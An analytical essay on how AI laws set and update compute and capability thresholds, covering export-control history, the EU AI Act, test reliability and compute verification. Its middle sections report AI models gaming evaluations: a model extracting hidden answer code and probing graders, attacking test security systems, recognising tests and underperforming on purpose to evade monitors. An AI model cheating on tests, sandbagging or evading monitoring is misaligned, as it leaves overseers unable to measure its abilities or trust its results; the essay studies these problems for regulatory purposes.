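Complaints about the measure itself had begun well before 2000. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), separate from the main panel's findings, called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Stanford study also considered MTOPS a poor benchmark, and that GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank all recommended abandoning it in 2000 and 2001. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would like to end the controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

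Part of the delay was technical. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, says experts had suggested alternatives since 1999. Some wanted to count processors, others to include memory or the speed of the connections between machines. Each idea either was hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed in December 2005 to replace its earlier measure with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted the change the following April. APP counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific work needs. It multiplies a machine's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, so an exporter needed a licence for a vector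 machine above about 0.83 trillion operations per second or any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

APP was simpler and better targeted at the machines that worried the government. Its weights were rough, as the bureau acknowledges for the 0.3. When officials chose the limit, they also considered what Chinese builders had already achieved with clusters, whereas in 2000 they had ignored clustering.

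But regulators still had to update the limits. Some of the new limits depended on manufacturers' projections of the chips they would be making by the end of 2007, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the APP limits again after the Wassenaar states' 2015 meeting. A better measure helps a regulator rank machines more accurately and can stay useful for years, but any fixed threshold on it becomes obsolete as machines improve.

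Regulators can also forget to update a number. When the bureau reviewed its rules in 2006, it found a clause on licence processing that still referred to 500 MTOPS. Officials had repeatedly overlooked the clause when they raised the main limit. Another part of the rules still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s.

### The European duty to update

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art", for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But the Commission decides when a change has become necessary, and the article sets no date for a review.

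From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre, working with the AI Office, consulted 15 outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. It published six studies from the project in October 2025, including one on compute by Erben and colleagues. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also propose that the enforcement authority review the number twice a year with help from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how quickly training is becoming more efficient.

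The proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover more models than the proposed target of 20. Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027. This supports the case for frequent reviews, but it also means that a single increase to 10^26, the main subject of public debate, would have lasted perhaps a year or two before the Commission needed to revise the threshold again.

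Some governments wanted a higher threshold for different reasons from the experts. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist best known in this field for warning about AI risks, also supported a revision, together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The experts and the two governments could therefore agree on raising the threshold in 2025 and still disagree at the next review. If a French company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the experts would have reason to keep it under scrutiny, while the governments would have reason to seek another increase.

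The Commission planned to brief member states on the matter in September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law, and the 2026 amendments to the act did not change the number in Article 51. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

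The Commission's online text of the EU AI Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so a change adopted in the autumn would probably not have taken effect by December. The threshold that negotiators agreed in December 2023 was therefore very probably still law three years later, several months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules attached to it.

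### Why the pressures conflict

A threshold is hard to keep up to date partly because there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same ability. Erben and colleagues give two reasons for raising it: a regulator can only evaluate so many models, and society may adapt to an ability that was once dangerous, for example because other AI systems help defend against it.

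These aims soon require very different thresholds. As a rough calculation, suppose that each year training becomes three times as efficient, the lower of the two rates considered earlier, and the largest runs grow fivefold. After two years, a regulator who started at 10^25 and wants to follow a fixed level of ability should have lowered the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24. One who wants to stay the same distance below the frontier should have raised it to 2.5 × 10^26, about 225 times the first regulator's threshold.

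Erben and colleagues recognise this and ask the Commission which aim it has. The act partly answers this by defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that definition, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and 10^25 is too low. But the frontier is only a stand-in for danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

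Social adaptation is the weakest argument for raising the threshold, at least as a general rule. Software companies can patch the flaws that an AI system finds, so the danger from a given level of hacking ability may fall within months, while defences against a new pathogen could take years. A compute threshold cannot distinguish between these cases, and no one has a measure of adaptation that regulators could use in a formula. Limited capacity for evaluation is a stronger argument, but legislators can also respond to it by hiring more evaluators or making the evaluations less demanding.

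### Four ways to update a threshold

The European Union uses a fixed number that the Commission can amend by delegated act, without new legislation. This should be fairly quick, but it has been slow because nothing happens unless the Commission acts. Once officials start discussing a change in public, the number also loses the predictability it should offer, because a company planning a model of 5 × 10^25 operations no longer knows whether the heavier duties will apply when the model is finished. Lobbying concentrates on one decision, and those who prefer the existing number only have to delay it.

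Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so this rule would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, half the figure they recommend. Updates would be automatic, so companies would have little reason to lobby over each one, though they would lobby hard over the original formula.

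The formula would depend on data that companies mostly keep secret, so errors in outsiders' estimates would carry over into the threshold. A single company could also raise the threshold for everyone, including its own smaller models, with one enormous training run. Using the trend across several frontier models, as the researchers also propose, would reduce both problems. Either way, models of a given size would soon be exempt. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about 17 months.

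Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology's annual review can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. Companies know when a change might come and would have time to prepare. They could also lobby twice, first at the department and then in the legislature, where the debate would at least be public. The first review is due by January 2027, so the process has no record yet. GAO's experience suggests that legislators can ignore expert advice for years when doing so has no consequences. California also has a reason to hesitate that Washington did not have in the 1990s. New York and Illinois use the same number, so if California changed it alone, companies would have to follow different thresholds in different states.

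The fastest way to update a threshold is to let an agency or the executive decide. American presidents raised the limit for Russia and China three times in the twelve months to January 2001. The drawback is that the regulated companies may supply most of the evidence, as the computer industry did. Companies could predict the limits fairly well because their own sales forecasts determined them, while anyone worried about the security consequences had much less influence. Congress tried to slow the process by making some increases wait six months after the president's report, a period later reduced to 60 days. Such a delay gives critics time to object, but the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so they would more than double in six months.

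For AI, a published formula based on the trend among frontier models is probably the best default, provided that the regulator can depart from it and must explain why when it does. Annual updates would suit developers better than twice-yearly ones, which could change the threshold up to four times during a two-year project. Older models would still fall below the threshold as it rose with the frontier, so the formula is best suited to expensive duties such as detailed evaluation.

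A separate, lower number could apply to light duties such as notifying the regulator, and it could stay fixed or fall as training became more efficient. The American export rules worked roughly like this for a time. In July 1999 the government set the licence limit for computer sales to civilian buyers in Russia and China at 12,300 MTOPS. Exporters would still have to give advance notice of any sale above 6,500 MTOPS, and officials would then have ten days to object.

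## Can a law set its limits by what a model can do?

A law can set its limits by what a model can do, as the EU AI Act formally does. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. But capabilities are hard to measure. In June 2026 a specialist testing group produced three estimates of one model's ability, the highest more than twenty times the lowest, and considered none of them robust. For now, tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it doesn't.

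### From a harm to a pass mark

To write a capability threshold, a regulator first names a harmful task, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid. It then chooses a test to stand in for the task, because it can't let a model attack a real grid. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by giving it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of time. The regulator also needs a pass mark, say success against half of the test's targets, and a consequence for models that reach it. The developer might have to protect the model better against theft, restrict who can use it, or stop developing it.

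The pass mark is the hardest part to justify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests deriving it from a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already have such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

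For AI, the regulator would work out how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and try to find the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. Suppose a government will accept one extra successful attack on a power grid per century because of AI, and expects 20 serious attempts a year. A model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. It is hard to imagine a test that could detect such a small change. If there are actually 200 attempts a year, the allowance falls to 0.005 percentage points.

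Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal but accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help companies and regulators choose capability thresholds. Capability thresholds should be the main basis for deciding when a developer needs more safeguards or has to pause, with compute used only as a first filter.

They also think that companies' own capability thresholds may be too strict in one respect, because companies mostly ask whether a model could contribute to a large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that is. The harm may be unlikely if attackers have no access to the model or defenders have prepared for it. Setting a risk threshold in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the researchers admit that this would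 give the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

### Three scores for one model

The non-profit METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model runs for ten hours. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

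METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

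No law requires a licence for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. If one did, whether a model needed a licence would depend heavily on the scoring rule.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
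| As success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the tasks' reliable range | Yes |

Even the first verdict is uncertain, because the interval extends well past 24 hours. The second interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure, the usual rule, makes sense for a measure of programming skill, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But breaking into the test environment is itself a skill, and one that is relevant to a law on cyberattacks. The usual rule also creates a bad incentive if the score sets a legal limit, because a developer whose model cheats a lot would get a lower score and could escape the licence. A regulator could repair the bugs and run the tasks again, though this would take time. It would also have to standardize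 the wording of the instructions, which METR thinks can affect how often models cheat.

METR also looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is probably the right way to judge a model when the main measurement fails, but it is an awkward basis for a legal limit. A company that lost its case on such a judgement would ask why the regulator had set the measured result aside.

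### What else can go wrong with a test

Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, retires two older tests for this reason. Saturation matters little if the pass mark is well below the maximum, since a model that scores 100% has clearly passed a mark of 60%. It matters more when a law is meant to identify the most advanced models, or when the hardest question in the test is much easier than the harmful task.

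A high score can also mislead if the questions or their answers were in the model's training data. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping its test secret or writing new questions, but then outsiders can't easily check the test.

A model's test results can vary greatly with its tools and reasoning effort. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for Terra, a cheaper model, on prompts designed to cause errors. Terra made errors on 16.7% of them at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort, so it would meet a legal limit of 10% only at the higher setting. The law would also have to specify whether testers get the public version, which refuses many dangerous requests, or one without those safeguards. The public version may be safer today, but someone who steals a copy of the model can try to remove its refusals.

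A failed test doesn't prove that a model is incapable. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Better tools or a cleverer prompt could raise the rate further. A success is much stronger evidence, because a working attack shows that the model can produce one.

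A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform on purpose without being caught. These findings make a low score harder to interpret, though neither shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability on its own initiative. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did slightly worse on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worried that it might be holding back, but said this was more a general fear than a reaction to those scores.

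### The Volkswagen comparison

Car regulators have had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned up the emission controls during it. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

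A predictable test measures only behaviour under test conditions, so a regulator should vary the conditions and check what happens in ordinary use. This applies to language models as it did to Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the two cases differ in other ways. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people who had approved it. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find.

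Measuring a car's emissions on the road is also fairly simple, because the car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey and an instrument can measure them. But a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may appear only when a skilled attacker gives it the right tools, which could happen once in many millions of conversations. Monitoring real use would help a regulator find such cases, but it can't measure what a model could do for someone who hasn't tried yet.

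Sol's cheating differs from that of Volkswagen's software, which made the cars look cleaner than they were. If METR had counted Sol's cheating as success, the model would have looked more capable at the assigned tasks than it had demonstrated.

### A European score for general ability

Two of the studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre deal with tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one score. Their example uses the results of more than 30 models on MMLU-Pro (academic questions), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They get the weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ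 most. With each result written as a fraction, the formula is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator chooses a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. A model that got 70%, 45%, 50% and 90% on the four tests would score 0.97, just below the threshold. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.01, above the threshold. The full proposal adds two tests of practical software and machine-learning work.

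To save money, developers would start with the cheapest test. In the study's example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and only models that also pass the second stage take the expensive tests. The researchers would drop a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its maximum, and would review the tests and the threshold every six months. They already suspected that HumanEval had reached this point by May 2025, so such a formula would soon need replacing.

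The study also considers developers who try to make their models score badly on purpose. It would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would use the regulator's result if the regulator got a much better score with the same method. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to help, because customers avoid models with poor scores. This seems right for mathematics and programming, but reputation would help much less with a test of bioweapons knowledge, because few customers would mind a low score.

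The method fits the act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it measures a model against its competitors rather than against a danger. A compute threshold that follows the frontier has the same weakness.

### Safety benchmarks and the code of practice

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a score for general ability is not enough, since a model with middling scores may still be good at something harmful. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful abilities and tendencies. One survey of the field covers 144 sets of safety tests. Tests for cybersecurity are the most mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He lists METR's time horizon among the measures for loss of control, so a regulator might consider a limit similar to the invented 24-hour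 one.

All models would take a cheap test of general ability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored above a minimum level, or were meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take the expensive safety tests. This keeps costs down but partly defeats the purpose, because a generally weak model that was good at designing pathogens could skip the expensive tests unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

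Safety benchmarks that look for harmful tendencies have the same problem, because a model that shows none during testing may still show them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Eight days later, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

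According to Vanschoren, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contained 16 safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers had to adopt a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and always had to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their evaluations had to be accurate in the test setting, carry over to the real world and give the same results when repeated. Providers could use benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

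Those are demanding scientific standards, and METR's trouble with Sol suggests that even specialists can't always meet them. According to the draft itself, safety evaluations lacked standards. Vanschoren also notes that the companies' own frameworks have no common standard, so two companies could test similar models and reach different conclusions.

### How OpenAI judged its own model

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a company applying its own threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

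OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. This was a sensible response to uncertain tests, because OpenAI took precautions before anyone had proved that Astra had the ability.

OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the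 computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This seems reasonable, and the new test and expert work make it more convincing than the perfect score alone. But the threshold has no number, and OpenAI had to decide how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". The examples it published concern browsers and an operating system. The threshold leaves the same room for judgement with later models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two versions of GPT-6.2 as Critical, although neither could solve the 15 hardest challenges in an outside firm's test and no model managed to attack a fully protected target.

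OpenAI also decided what the consequences would be. According to Help Net Security, the framework calls for the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, then released the model two days later. It had already delayed parts of the work for several weeks, so the threshold probably affected its behaviour. At first, it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

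A company can also change its own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework just as Astra approached the highest cyber threshold. The breach was an attack by other OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The revision may well be an improvement, but if the threshold had been in a statute, OpenAI would have needed the legislature's agreement to change it.

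### A rough measure of the right thing

Defenders of capability thresholds can admit all these faults and still prefer them to compute thresholds, because a rough measure of the danger can be more useful than a precise measure of something loosely related to it. Developers can count compute fairly precisely, but models trained with similar amounts can differ greatly in ability. OpenAI learned from the expert assessment that Astra would break out of a browser, which it could not have learned from any count of operations.

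This argument supports using a test to impose duties more strongly than it supports using one to exempt a model. If a model has produced a working attack on a well-protected system, a regulator doesn't need an exact score to require stronger safeguards. A low score, however, may come from poor tools, little effort or a badly chosen task. A law could therefore let a clear success trigger the heavier duties at once and let a poor result reduce them only for a limited period. Developers would still know from the compute count, before training, that their model would be examined.

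Outside evaluators would make both kinds of result more trustworthy. They could choose the tests and the scoring rule before seeing the results. They could also publish alternative scores, as METR did with Sol's three, whereas a company might have chosen the one that suited it.

METR's work also shows the limits of present arrangements. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on private information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, because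 that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. At each level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's statements. Current practice reaches the first level at best. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They also propose that audit findings lapse when the model or its surroundings change enough to undermine them, which would suit a capability threshold well.

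The EU is considering having evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access like an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. The questions include who would be qualified, whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how long a company could delay publication, and whether a report should state when the company has removed material that affects the conclusions.

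## Can anyone check that a compute limit is being kept?

A regulator can roughly check the compute figure a developer declares, but nobody can yet be confident of finding a large training run that a developer keeps secret. Developers and cloud companies already keep the records needed to check declared figures. To find a secret run, the regulator has to know who owns or rents enough chips for one, including in countries where its own laws don't apply. Decent checks on declared figures can be enough for a law that uses compute only to trigger further duties. A cap needs both kinds of check, because a developer with a reason to exceed it also has a reason to hide the run.

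### Checking a declared figure

The simplest check is to compare estimates of training compute made in different ways. Under Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the compute, time and energy used in training. Article 91 allows the Commission to request those documents, so this check needs no new law. Erben and colleagues want two estimates from each developer, and the regulator could make a third from the electricity used.

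Llama 3.1 405B shows how the third estimate would work. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported would take up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. A regulator who knew only the electricity use could divide it by 700 watts to get the chip-hours, then calculate the same 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP as the hardware-based method. The result would be rough, because chips don't always draw full power and cooling uses electricity too.

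Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Some tolerance is necessary because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but tenfold is as wide as the gap between the European and American thresholds. If Meta had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, the estimate based on electricity use would have been nearly five times as high, still within the tenfold limit. It would be better to start asking questions at a threefold gap.

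A bigger weakness is that the developer supplies all the inputs. Comparing them with each other catches mistakes and careless lies, but a regulator can't confirm any of them without access to the hardware or help from someone who has it.

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing. A customer who uses 20,000 chips joined by a fast network for three months is probably training a large model. A regulator can use these records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used for training. The true figure may be lower, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

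Software can help to tell training from other work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers based on power use, network traffic and processor activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if training runs are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags may be something else. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 large jobs, including 100 training runs, and the classifier is right about 95% of each group. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. No one has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who are trying to mislead them. They are more useful for deciding which customers to question than for proving a violation.

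The legal problems are harder than the technical ones. The European Union would have to make cloud companies hand over their records, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would suit a developer that rents chips from an independent company, but it would be much less useful for one like Google, which runs its own cloud.

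### Finding an undeclared run

Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. Each provider would record who owns the customer and what the computing is for. Under a 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At the speed Clark assumed, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP equals about 3.5 million H100 hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at around 1.7 million.

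President Biden's 2023 order contained a basic version of this, under which American cloud companies were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and report them to the Commerce Department. A single company can do this fairly easily, but no system yet combines several companies' records.

Some developers own their chips, so a regulator would also need a register of large clusters. Part of it could come from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100s. For the rest, the law could require owners to report their clusters, as the 2023 order did, and chip sellers to report large sales. Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

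Governments can also use satellite images, heat and electricity consumption to look for unreported clusters. This gets easier as training runs get bigger and draw more power. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts in training. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for much of Llama's training could draw more than 11,000 kilowatts. However, a power meter can't distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Erben and colleagues would use covert monitoring only as a last resort against developers suspected of persistent fraud, because it is so intrusive.

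Two other checks help with both tasks. One is to estimate a model's compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI did. This needs no confidential information, and a regulator could use it for spot checks on models that developers say are far below the threshold. But the estimate is weak evidence that a developer under-reported its compute, because efficiency varies widely and a developer whose model scores unusually well may have trained it more efficiently.

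Governments can also protect employees who report violations. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. A frontier training run involves many engineers, and any of them could tell the regulator about something outsiders can't see, such as a false figure in an otherwise consistent report. But a regulator can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and a lack of reports doesn't prove that a developer is keeping to the limit.

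| Check | Task | Legal power needed in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Declared figures | Already in the AI Act |
| Cloud records | Declared figures | A new duty on cloud companies and cooperation from other countries, or the developer's consent |
| Identifying customers | Undeclared runs | A new duty on cloud companies and cooperation from other countries |
| Register of clusters | Undeclared runs | A new duty on owners and chip sellers; intelligence powers for covert monitoring |
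| Inference from test scores | Both | None if the scores are public |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Already in the AI Act and the 2019 directive |
| Meters built into chips | Both | Agreement among many governments and chipmakers |

### How ready are the tools?

In two studies published in 2026, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated how close such tools are to practical use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers twenty mechanisms that work through chips, data centres and cloud records. *Beyond Training* covers another twenty that apply during inference. Both studies include mechanisms for monitoring what computers do, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits.

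| Rating | Hardware study | Inference study |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | A major provider already uses a commercial component |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | The component exists; integrating or scaling it takes two to three years |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | Key components are missing; five to ten years |
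| Speculative | No clear way to build it | An academic idea only |

The two scales differ slightly, although Ansari calls them identical. A working prototype is enough for the top rating in the first study, while the second requires a component in commercial use.

The hardware study gives its top rating to cloud billing records, to workload classifiers (only for cooperative customers) and to power monitoring (only for coarse detection). It rates customer identification as near-term. The most ambitious monitoring tool, a meter inside the chip that counts operations, still requires R&D.

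These meters would take up little space on the chip. One design would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they would need much better protection. No working prototype of a secure meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

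The hardware study's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Domestic regulators can rely on cloud companies, which have to obey the law, but rival governments would want proof that doesn't depend on each other's companies. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works to a similar standard.

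In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates none of the twenty inference mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fifteen of them have commercial components already in use, but this rating covers only whether a component is available, and it assumes a cooperative company running the model and users with low to medium capabilities. Telling treaty negotiators that fifteen of the twenty are ready would therefore be very misleading.

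The ratings in both studies are one researcher's judgements. For the inference study, a second person independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing on five and being one step more pessimistic on the other two. Ansari measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one different answer could change either figure considerably. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which tools are far from ready, but they are less reliable for one-step differences.

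### The American limit on rented chips

In November 2026 the United States began to enforce a compute limit through customer checks like those just described. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently rent the same chips abroad, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew quickly to serve them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

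The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect when it was published on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they are for a data centre that will give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that work as a single unit.

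TPP measures how fast a chip is, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works on. American export rules define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of 2. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays practically the same, unlike a plain count of operations per second.

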